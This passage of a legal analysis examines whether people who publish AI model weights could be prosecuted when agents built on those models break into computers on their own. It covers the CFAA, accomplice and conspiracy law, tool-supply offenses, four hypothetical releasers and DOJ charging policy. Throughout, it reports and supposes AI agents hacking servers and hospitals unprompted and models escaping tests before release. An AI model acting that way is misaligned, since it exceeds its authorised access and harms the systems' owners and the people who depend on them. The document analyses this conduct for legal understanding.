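Bailey and Raj have the better reading of the current CFAA. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise finds that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 telling the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order cannot remove an element of a crime.

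### Other people's crimes without another person

If the releaser did not access anything, a prosecutor might look for a crime that the releaser helped someone else commit. The government can convict someone of aiding and abetting even if the main offender is never caught or is acquitted in a separate trial, but it still has to prove that the crime took place.

In the earlier example, a firm's cost-cutting agent broke into another company's servers. Nobody at the firm intended the access, so nobody there committed the CFAA offense, however careless they were. Aiding a crime requires that someone commit it, so whoever released the model could not be guilty of aiding the hack.

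In Storm's case, the Ronin thieves were plainly criminals whether or not he helped them. A rogue AI incident might involve no guilty person. Even Section 1960's knowledge prong depends partly on someone having committed a crime, since it covers funds derived from "a criminal offense". If a rogue agent stole ether and sent it through a mixer, the mixer's developers could argue that the ether did not come from a criminal offense because no person had committed one.

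Someone may become guilty after the agent has already broken in. Suppose the firm's manager finds out that the agent is inside the other company's servers and lets it continue because the free computing is useful. The manager now intends the access, and an engineer who knowingly helps keep the agent running could be an accomplice. The releaser published the model months earlier and gave no help after the manager formed that intent.

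A neighboring provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if that person had done it directly. It applies even if no helper or user is guilty. Prosecutors use it when a criminal works through an innocent person, as when a smuggler hides drugs in a traveler's suitcase.

The provision could apply to a releaser who trains a model to attack a rival's servers whenever it runs as an agent, and then publishes it as an ordinary coding assistant. The people who download it would be innocent, like the traveler. A prosecutor might not even need § 2(b), because deliberately sending out damaging code can violate the CFAA directly. Although § 2(b) doesn't require a guilty user, the prosecutor must still prove the releaser's intent, and "willfully" excludes a releaser who merely knew that an agent might misbehave.

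Conspiracy requires a human partner. Federal courts generally hold that a person who agrees to a crime only with an undercover officer has not conspired, because the officer never intended to carry it out. A program doesn't count as a partner either. The California complaint describes about 700 OpenAI agents in the July incident. If they had been people coordinating a break-in through a message board, prosecutors would have had excellent evidence of a conspiracy.

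Colleagues at a company can conspire with each other, but only if they agree to commit a crime. Two executives who agree to publish a model they know to be risky have generally not conspired, because they have only agreed to take a risk. If they agree to publish it so that it will break into a competitor's network, they have conspired.

### Crimes that do not require intent

A few federal crimes do not require a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a national supermarket chain, who was fined $250 after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse where the chain stored food. Park had delegated sanitation to subordinates, but the Court held that an officer with the authority to prevent or correct a violation of the food and drug law could be guilty without having taken part in it.

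Penalties under the responsible corporate officer doctrine can include jail. Two egg company executives each received three months after their eggs gave people salmonella in 2010. But the doctrine depends on a statute that already punishes the violation without proof of intent, and no such federal law covers AI models. If Congress passed one, a releaser could argue, as *Park* allows, that they were powerless to prevent the violation. That defense would be strong if the violation involved copies already in circulation, but weak if it was publishing the model.

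Charges that don't require intent are more realistic under state law, at least where people are hurt. States punish reckless killing, and many also punish recklessly putting others in danger of serious physical injury. No injuries were reported in the 2026 intrusions, so these crimes would not apply to them. They could apply if an agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died.

Product makers have usually escaped such charges. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, arguing that executives had known of the defect and put cost ahead of safety. The jury acquitted the company. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

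Just Security treats both cases as signs of how hard it is to convict a developer. The Uber case also suggests that after a fatal rogue incident, prosecutors would first consider the person who was supposed to be supervising the agent. They would have trouble making a case against the releaser, because they would need to show that releasing the model caused the death and was reckless at the time of release. If someone else fine-tuned the model and another person connected it to a hospital, the releaser can blame both.

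Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to somebody who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison suits a company testing its own agents. Someone who releases a model's weights is more like a person who gives away tiger cubs, and a court would have to ask how dangerous the model was and what precautions each new user took. The releaser's position would be much worse if the model had repeatedly broken out of tests before publication.

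### Laws against supplying a tool

If supplying the tool were itself a crime, it would not matter that no person had used it to commit one. Under several laws, a supplier can be guilty before anybody uses the product.

Federal wiretap law (18 U.S.C. § 2512) prohibits making or selling a device if the person knows or has reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. It also prohibits some advertising of such devices. Hammad Akbar sold StealthGenie, a phone app that secretly recorded calls and messages. In 2014, he pleaded guilty under this law and paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had spied on anyone.

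The copyright law that Eric Corley violated with his DVD program is similar. It covers tools that are primarily designed to get around copy protection, have little other commercial purpose, or are knowingly marketed for that use. A supplier commits a crime only by acting willfully and for commercial advantage or private gain, and willfulness can be hard to prove. In 2002, a jury acquitted the Russian company ElcomSoft, which had sold a program that removed protections from Adobe's electronic books.

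In February 2025, the British government proposed an offense aimed at AI in its Crime and Policing Bill. As introduced, the bill would make it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. This includes information in electronic form, which would cover model weights. The offense would apply to a model that someone had fine-tuned to produce such images, but not to a general image model merely because an abuser could misuse it. Parliament may have changed the wording since the bill was introduced.

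Britain also has a broader law on hacking tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a computer offense or help with one. As worded, this could cover someone who released a model without wanting anyone to use it for hacking. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the releaser believed this particular model was likely to be used that way, and "likely" should mean more than that one user in a million will commit a crime. A rogue agent would complicate prosecution here too, because the likely use must be an offense, and the British hacking offenses also require a guilty mind.

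The CFAA has no equivalent ban on hacking tools. Its closest provision makes it a crime to traffic in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud, and model weights are not passwords.

Congress could make it a crime to supply an AI model designed mainly for breaking into computers. It could draw on the wording of US wiretap and copyright laws to limit the offense to specialized products, which would usually exclude general-purpose models. A broader ban on models that are good at hacking would also cover tools that defenders need. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to investigate the OpenAI attack.

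### Four releasers compared

Suppose four companies release the same general-purpose model. In each case, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's records system without anyone instructing it to.

Alder tests the model for hacking ability, publishes the weights with the results, and does nothing more. Birch publishes the weights, learns from a security firm that agents using them have been breaking into hospitals on their own, and keeps releasing faster versions. Cedar publishes the weights and also hosts the model for a fee. It knows that several accounts belong to rogue agents that pay in cryptocurrency and use its service to break into hospitals, and it keeps accepting their payments. Elm retrains the model to remove its safeguards and advertises it on a forum for people who break into computers.

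| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Publishes once | Publishes again after the warning | Runs the agents' model on its own machines | Removes safeguards and advertises to intruders |
| **Knowledge** | General risk of misuse | Specific pattern of break-ins | Specific accounts and what they are doing | What its customers want the model for |
| **Intent that break-ins succeed** | None | Little evidence | Disputed | Strong evidence |
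| **Control over the agent** | None | None over existing copies | Can cut it off at any time | None after download |
| **Speech defense** | Strongest of the four | Fairly strong for the weights | Weak, because hosting is a service | Weak, because the advertising encourages crime |
| **Likeliest charge** | None | State recklessness, if someone dies | CFAA | Aiding and abetting |

Alder's legal position depends on what the tests found. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments because a written record can help defeat a claim of recklessness. But the record would help a prosecutor if it showed that the model regularly attacked real systems without being told to and that Alder published the model anyway. Even then, a hacking charge against Alder would be weak, because the charge requires intentional access and recklessness about what an agent may do doesn't meet that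 requirement.

Birch's warning shows that Birch had a new chance to act each time it prepared a version, although there is no gang for Birch to be helping, as there was in the ransomware report discussed earlier. A prosecutor in a state where a patient had died could compare Birch to Marjorie Knoller, who kept walking her dogs after the warnings. The prosecutor would have to prove that the agent was running one of the later versions, since Birch could not have recalled the first. Birch would be much safer from prosecution if those versions also made the behavior less common.

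Cedar is the most exposed to charges under the CFAA. Its machines contact the hospital, it knows that the hospital has not agreed, and it could close the accounts today. If a court follows the Ninth Circuit and looks for a person behind the access, Cedar may be the only candidate, so the lack of a human criminal hurts Cedar even though it protects the others. Cedar would reply that it sells computing power to everyone on the same terms, as Cox sold internet connections, and that it wants the fees, not the break-ins. A jury might not believe that a company that knowingly serves such customers is indifferent to what they do. Publishing the weights adds almost nothing to the case against Cedar.

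Like the people who ran Backpage, a website for prostitution ads, Elm changed its product to suit criminals. Backpage's staff edited ads to hide what was for sale and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules, and several of its officers pleaded guilty or were convicted. Just Security contrasts them with FedEx, which prosecutors accused of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as other customers, and prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial.

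But Elm's guilt as an accomplice still depends on its customers. If a buyer tells an agent to break into a hospital, the buyer commits a crime that Elm meant to assist. If the agent then attacks one of the hospital's suppliers, which the buyer never mentioned, it is doubtful that Elm aided a second crime. And if the only break-in is one that nobody ordered, there is no completed hacking offense for Elm to have aided, whatever it advertised or intended. Federal law has no general crime of trying to aid an offense that never takes place, and its solicitation statute covers only violent felonies. A law against supplying intrusion tools would apply to Elm from the day it posted the advertisement.

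## Whether prosecutors would bring such a case

Federal prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and judges almost never overrule those choices. A developer's risk therefore depends on the Justice Department's priorities as well as on the law. For cryptocurrency, the department's policy starts with the memo "Ending Regulation by Prosecution", which Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, sent to all department employees on 7 April 2025. There appears to be no similar memo for AI, so people who release models have to judge their risk from the crypto policy and a few remarks by officials.

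### What Blanche told prosecutors

Blanche accused the Biden administration of a "reckless strategy of regulation by prosecution" and wrote that the department "is not a digital assets regulator". He disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team and ordered prosecutors to close investigations that did not fit the new policy. He wanted them to focus on people who cheat crypto investors or use crypto in other crimes, such as hacking, terrorism and drug trafficking.

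His clearest instruction concerns what he called regulatory violations, which include operating without a state license or federal registration under prongs (A) and (B) of Section 1960. *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets*, a summary by Cohen, Wible and colleagues at the law firm White & Case, explains that prosecutors should not charge such violations in crypto cases unless the defendant knew of the requirement and willfully violated it. Exceptions to the policy need the deputy attorney general's approval.

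Cleary Gottlieb's *Ending Regulation by Prosecution* (2025) points out that prosecutors do not usually have to prove that a defendant knew the legal requirement. Blanche therefore gave real protection to developers who had never heard of the rule, but less to those who had taken legal advice. Norris and colleagues argue that Lewellen, their client with the unpublished crowdfunding program, knows the government thinks developers like him must register, so a prosecutor could call his failure to register willful. If they are right, a developer who asks a court whether he must register has less protection than one who never checked.

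That reading is probably too pessimistic. Willfulness usually means knowing that one is breaking the law, so someone who honestly thinks FinCEN's guidance exempts them can say they did not know they were breaking it. DeFi Education Fund's *DOJ Issues Memo Calling for the End of “Regulation by Prosecution”* (2025) treats the memo as confirmation that good-faith reliance on the guidance should not lead to criminal liability.

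Blanche also promised that the department would stop targeting exchanges, mixers and offline wallets "for the acts of their end users". On its own, that promise would have ended both mixer cases, but he made an exception for investigations that fit the department's priorities, which include thefts by hackers. A prosecutor could easily fit the Ronin theft into the exception. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ's New Crypto Crime Guidance Muddies the Prosecutorial Waters* noted that two of the memo's objectives seem to conflict, and Cohen and colleagues found the policy on exchanges and other platforms unclear.

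Blanche's memo did not change the department's reading of the law. He wrote that the limit on charging regulatory violations "is not required by law" and that he was imposing it "as a matter of discretion". A later deputy attorney general can withdraw the memo, and courts generally do not dismiss charges because a prosecutor ignored an internal policy.

In a footnote that matters most for the mixer cases, Blanche excluded the knowledge prong from the policy. Storm's jury convicted him under that prong, and Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty under it. The distinction makes some sense, since fair notice matters less to someone who knowingly moves stolen money. But it meant prosecutors could drop the registration charges, follow the memo's clearest rule and still send all three men to prison.

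Little of this carries over to AI. Blanche wrote only about digital assets, and his main concession was on licensing offenses, which do not exist for model weights. Someone who released a model could cite his promise about end users as a sign of the department's general attitude. However, a serious rogue AI incident would probably involve hacking, one of the priorities he excepted.

### Galeotti's speech

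Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, went further in August 2025, two weeks after Storm's conviction. In *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, he told a crypto industry audience in Wyoming that the department would not use indictments "as a lawmaking tool". He also said it would not approve new charges under the knowledge prong against a third party if the software was "truly decentralized" and only automated transactions between users, and the third party did not have custody and control of users' assets. He explained that many developers had relied on regulatory guidance, which might not bind the department but could influence its charging decisions.

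Galeotti's statement covered only "new" charges, so it did not affect Storm's case. It is also unclear whether Tornado Cash would have met the other conditions. The pools would probably have qualified on their own, but Galeotti said prosecutors would consider all of a person's conduct and services "end-to-end", and Storm's prosecutors had treated the pools, the website and the relayers as one service. Samourai would have had more difficulty meeting the conditions, because the founders' own server matched its users.

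Even a developer who met every condition could face "other charges" if prosecutors saw criminal intent. In Storm's case, these were the laundering and sanctions counts. They are harder to prove than the Section 1960 count, but they carry much longer maximum sentences, which makes a trial riskier for the defendant and increases the pressure to plead guilty.

It is also unclear how much of the department the promise covers. Galeotti said he had put Blanche's policy into his guidance for Criminal Division prosecutors. The U.S. attorney's office in Manhattan, which brought both mixer cases, is separate from that division. It must follow the deputy attorney general's orders, but Lewellen's lawyers complain that it has "unique autonomy" and claims power over almost anything connected to Manhattan.

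Galeotti's remarks about criminal law in general are the most useful to AI developers. He said that aiding and abetting and conspiracy both require specific intent, so a person who merely contributes code to an open-source project, without intending to assist a crime, is not criminally liable. He added that developers of "neutral tools" generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent, and that the law is "technology neutral".

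A lawyer for someone who had only published model weights would certainly quote that passage, in which a senior official states the rule that the Supreme Court applied to the gun manufacturers. But the Manhattan prosecutors also say they must prove intent. They disagree with Storm about whether running and improving a service after learning of criminal use is enough to prove intent, and Galeotti did not address that question.

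### Storm's retrial as a test of the policy

Prosecutors told the court in May 2025 that trying Storm was "consistent with the letter and spirit" of Blanche's memo. Cleary Gottlieb's lawyers had expected the memo to lead prosecutors to drop all or part of some high-profile cases. In Storm's case, prosecutors dropped only the registration theory, and when the jury deadlocked on two counts, they asked for a retrial.

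The request is consistent with Galeotti's statement that the department would keep prosecuting money laundering and sanctions evasion, the subjects of the two counts. But the department already had one conviction, so after the deadlock it could easily have ended the case by declining to retry the other counts, without admitting a mistake. According to *Vegas 2026* (L33tz, 2026), Storm's lawyer Keri Axel said the department could not credibly claim to have "changed the game" while still prosecuting him.

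Prosecutors are often reluctant to abandon a case after years of work, so new cases would be a better guide than the retrial to what they would start today. Lewellen's lawyers had every reason to list any recent prosecution of a developer whose software never held users' money, but in July 2026 they relied on the cases against Storm and the Samourai founders, both of which predate the memo. This suggests that Blanche's policy, or the change of administration behind it, has affected which cases prosecutors start.

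### Lewellen's suit

In response to Lewellen's suit, the government argued in May 2025 that his business plan was different from the conduct in its earlier prosecutions, according to Law360's *Lewellen v. Bondi*. But it told the judge that it "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute", because it lacked information about his program, Pharos. It also argued that neither the Constitution nor FinCEN's guidance would prevent a prosecution.

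Government lawyers have an ordinary reason to avoid such promises. If they declared Pharos lawful and Lewellen later changed it, or knowingly helped a criminal group that was using it, he could cite the promise as a defense. But they could have given a conditional answer, because the complaint described the program in detail and the court had to accept that description as true at that stage.

A federal court can hear a suit like this only if the person suing faces a credible threat of prosecution. Judge Reed O'Connor held in March 2026 that Lewellen faced no such threat. He accepted that Tornado Cash and Samourai also never held users' money, but wrote that "similarity of the tools does not establish similarity of conduct". In his view, the government had targeted money laundering in those cases, and Lewellen does not plan to launder anything. He also cited Blanche's memo.

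That is a fair description of Lewellen's intentions, but Storm's jury also failed to agree that Storm had conspired to launder money. And Lewellen plans to do most of what Judge Failla relied on when she let Storm's case go to trial. He would promote the program, take a fee from each successful campaign, and pay for and maintain a website where people start campaigns. If a thief used Pharos and somebody told Lewellen about it, he would be in much the same position as Storm was after the first hacks. O'Connor's ruling would not protect him then, because it did not decide whether publishing or running Pharos is legal.

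Coin Center, which supports the suit, calls the result a "Catch-22" in *Continuing the fight for developer rights with appeal to Fifth Circuit*, because a developer cannot challenge the law without first risking a felony charge. In *Non-prosecution promises are not enough*, it accepts that the memo is "directionally correct" but objects that it is not binding.

Lewellen filed a notice of appeal on 3 April 2026 and the opening brief on 1 July. The brief's best point about the memo is that courts decide whether someone may sue based on the facts on the day they filed the complaint, and Blanche issued the memo after that. Norris and colleagues add that the memo would help Lewellen even if it counted, because Blanche could have rejected the department's broad reading of Section 1960 but chose only to use it less. They also cite earlier Fifth Circuit decisions that give "heavy weight" to a government's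 refusal to rule out prosecution.

The crypto investment firm Paradigm filed a brief supporting Lewellen, citing the request to retry Storm as proof that the threat of prosecution is real. Paradigm reports that some developers are shelving projects, moving abroad or blocking American users. The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. Lewellen's lawyers ask it to send the case back to O'Connor, so even if Lewellen wins the appeal, the legality of Pharos would remain undecided.

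An AI developer who brought a similar suit would probably have a harder time. Lewellen can point to a particular statute and to two prosecutions in which the government applied it to similar software. The AI developer could not name a federal prosecution of anyone for publishing model weights, and would have to explain which crime the government might charge. If Lewellen loses the appeal, a similar suit by an AI developer in Texas would have very little chance of success.

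### "Helping and knowing"

In April 2026 Blanche, by then acting attorney general, spoke on a panel about code as speech at a Bitcoin conference in Las Vegas. He said developers would not be investigated or charged if they were not themselves the criminal user and were "not helping and knowing" that a user was committing crimes with their software. He added that being a coder does not excuse laundering money or violating sanctions.

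Blanche spoke of developers who both know of misuse and help with it, so a developer who only knows should be safe. L33tz reads him more broadly, to mean that learning of misuse is enough to make a developer a target. Peter Van Valkenburgh, who now leads Coin Center, asked what would count as knowing or helping. If prosecutors treat every improvement to a service as help, as they did at Storm's April hearing, then a developer who learns of misuse and keeps working on the service meets both conditions.

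Blanche also did not mention intent, which Galeotti had stressed eight months earlier. The difference would matter to Birch, the company in the last section that kept publishing faster versions of its model after a warning. Under Galeotti's rule, Birch is safe from a charge of aiding a hacker unless it wanted the break-ins to happen, whereas under Blanche's the charge would depend on whether a faster version helps the hacker. Blanche was speaking on a conference panel and may have been imprecise, but developers had gone there to hear exactly what conduct could get them prosecuted.

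Prosecutors would find it easy to prove that most AI companies knew about misuse of their models. Storm's prosecutors used emails from people who complained about misuse, his Google searches about well-known hacks, and his messages to colleagues worrying about press coverage. Security staff at large AI companies produce similar records every day, and several companies publish reports on how criminals use their models. If knowledge and loosely defined help were enough for criminal liability, the most careful companies would create the most evidence against themselves.

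Blanche also promised that the department would not take away a person's liberty where no developed regulation clearly points to the law they are violating. If he meant this literally, it would matter a great deal to AI developers, because no federal regulation governs when they may publish weights. But his audience had come to hear about crypto, and aiding and abetting is a crime whether or not an agency has written rules for the industry.

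### What officials have said about AI

The closest thing to a federal statement about open-weight models came from FBI Director Kash Patel at a hearing in September 2026, when he was questioned by Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the break-ins by AI companies' models. Tucker reports that Patel wanted the FBI to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Patel said the government could not punish people who "created something lawfully" if a criminal then changed it and passed it on.

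That describes a releaser whose model somebody else fine-tuned for crime, and Patel clearly thought such a person should not face punishment. He did not discuss a criminal who uses the weights unchanged, though it would be strange to treat the releaser worse in that case. He also did not discuss a model that goes rogue when no criminal has touched it. That case is harder because the releaser cannot point to a criminal as the cause, but did not build the model to commit crimes either.

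Patel's answer offers limited assurance. He was talking partly about how to use the FBI's resources, and the FBI does not decide whom to charge. It also investigated the mixer developers, some of whom would say that they too had created something lawfully.

Blanche has committed the department to even less on AI. He has said it has no plans to regulate AI but will investigate "anyone associated with AI" who violates criminal law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed exempting AI companies from liability, so the administration may not want to protect them from every consequence.

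President Trump's June 2026 order to prioritize AI hacking cases is aimed at people who use AI to hack, not people who only publish models. But more investigations of users could bring releasers to prosecutors' attention. An agent who seizes a hacker's computer will learn which model the hacker ran, and may find messages in which someone at the company that made the model gave advice.

Jay Clayton, who ran the Manhattan office when it asked to retry Storm, is now director of national intelligence. In October 2026 Trump also put him in charge of a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. The director of national intelligence does not bring criminal charges, but Clayton may advise the president after a serious incident. He publicly defended the verdict against Storm. His defense relied on the service the founders ran, so it gives little indication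 of how he would view someone who published weights for free.

### Prosecutors outside the Justice Department

Federal policy does not bind state prosecutors, and a president cannot pardon anyone for a state crime. State recklessness laws fit the careless release of a model better than the federal hacking statute does. Most state attorneys general and local prosecutors are elected, which gives them a reason to act when people in their state have died.

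In April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. Florida law treats a person who aids or counsels a crime as a principal offender. Applying that law to a company would require proof that the company intended to help, and intent is no easier to prove from a chatbot's answers than from an agent's hacking. Still, the investigation shows that a state prosecutor will use criminal powers against an AI company without any public evidence that the company wanted the crime to happen.

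In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about chatbot conversations that had harmed users. They warned that some of those conversations might violate state criminal laws and that developers could be held responsible. Sending a letter takes much less effort than prosecuting, and many state attorneys general have limited power to start criminal cases, since local prosecutors handle most such cases. Still, the warning was unusually broad and came from officials of both parties.

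Both of these concern chatbots that companies host. ChatGPT's answers came from OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI had records that investigators could demand. If the gunman had used a downloaded model, any logs would have been on his own computer, and the releaser could not have noticed the conversation. Florida's theory would be considerably weaker against that releaser, although an angry public might not care about the difference.

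State prosecutors also have trouble reaching defendants in other states. A governor must normally return a suspect who fled the state that brought the charges, but has more discretion if the suspect was outside that state at the time of the alleged crime. In 2025 New York's governor refused to extradite a doctor whom Louisiana had charged with sending abortion pills there. A governor whose state depends on AI companies could likewise refuse to extradite someone who released a model. That person would still have to avoid traveling to the state that brought the charges, and possibly to other states that would cooperate with it.

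The Dutch case against Alexey Pertsev shows that American policy gives developers abroad little protection. Dutch authorities arrested him in August 2022, days after the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, and a Dutch court convicted him more than a year before Storm's trial. The Fifth Circuit's ruling, the end of the sanctions and the Blanche memo all came after his conviction, and none of them ended the Dutch case, which is now on appeal.

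Dutch law also makes intent easier to prove, because a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance that something will happen can count as having intended it. An American court would usually call that recklessness, which is not enough for aiding and abetting. The Dutch rule could matter to a releaser in the Netherlands whose own tests had shown that the model often broke into real systems. A small chance that one user in a million will misuse the model should not count as considerable, and a prosecutor would still need to find a crime that fits.

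The appeal therefore matters to people who release models in Europe. If the appeals court upholds the conviction because the mixer was by its nature a tool for criminals, the reasoning will not extend to a general-purpose model. If the court instead relies on Pertsev's decision to continue after learning about the thefts, the ruling could be a much better guide to how Dutch judges would treat a company like Birch.

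### What would change the odds

A federal case against someone who only published general-purpose weights currently looks unlikely. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring charges only when they expect the evidence to win a conviction that will survive an appeal, and the available charges are a poor fit for such a person. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, so a prosecutor would be charging someone for conduct the government had promoted.

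A terrible incident could change that quickly. The 2026 intrusions produced few sympathetic victims, and at least two of the companies had not noticed anything wrong. If an agent shut down a hospital and patients died, prosecutors would have grieving families, a clear story to tell a jury, and a wider choice of state charges. The hacking victims who testified against Storm similarly showed jurors whom the mixer had hurt.

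Warnings before the incident would probably matter almost as much. If outside researchers had told the company that its model attacked hospitals, and an executive had replied that the launch date could not move, a prosecutor could build the case around that reply. It could support a state recklessness charge, though it would not prove intent. It would also make a decision not to charge harder to defend in public.

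Prosecutors would also ask who else they could charge. As in the Uber case, they would look first at whoever was supervising the agent. But that person might be anonymous, live abroad or have done nothing careless, and prosecutors could then turn to the releaser. Storm was in a similar position, because he lived in Washington state while the hackers who robbed Ronin were out of reach. If no user was guilty, the legal case against the releaser would be weaker, but prosecutors would be under more pressure to bring it.

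Whether prosecutors would bring a case depends heavily on where the releaser lives. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an indictment of the people behind a Chinese model such as DeepSeek-R1 might never lead to a trial. Prosecutors sometimes charge people they cannot arrest, as they did with Semenov, and they can wait for a defendant to travel to a country that would extradite them. But an investigation with little prospect of an arrest uses staff needed for other cases, and the government might prefer to restrict the model's use or sanction the company. American releasers could therefore face most of the criminal risk even if foreign models do most of the damage.

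Unlike Storm, a large American company could settle through a deferred prosecution agreement, which the department often uses in corporate cases. The company pays a penalty and accepts conditions, and the department later drops the charge if the company complies. A company might sign one even if the charge were weak, to avoid years of uncertainty. Other developers would then read the conditions as a list of what prosecutors expect, even though no judge had decided whether releasing the model was a crime.

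The least predictable factor is who will be in office when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The Biden administration charged the mixer developers, and its successor condemned that approach but kept both cases going, so a new president may change priorities without ending existing prosecutions. A later administration could also be more willing to prosecute. Most federal crimes have a five-year limit on bringing charges, so prosecutors who considered it a crime to publish a model in December 2026 would usually have until December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term, to charge someone.

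If a later administration charged someone for releasing a model, that person might argue that the current administration had said the conduct was legal. Courts recognize a defense for people who reasonably relied on an official's statement that something was lawful. Blanche's memo would not support this defense well, because he wrote that the limits were discretionary and did not mention AI. Galeotti's statement about open-source contributors is more helpful because it describes the law itself. But it protects only people who had no specific intent to assist a crime, and a prosecutor who brought the case would claim to have evidence of that intent.
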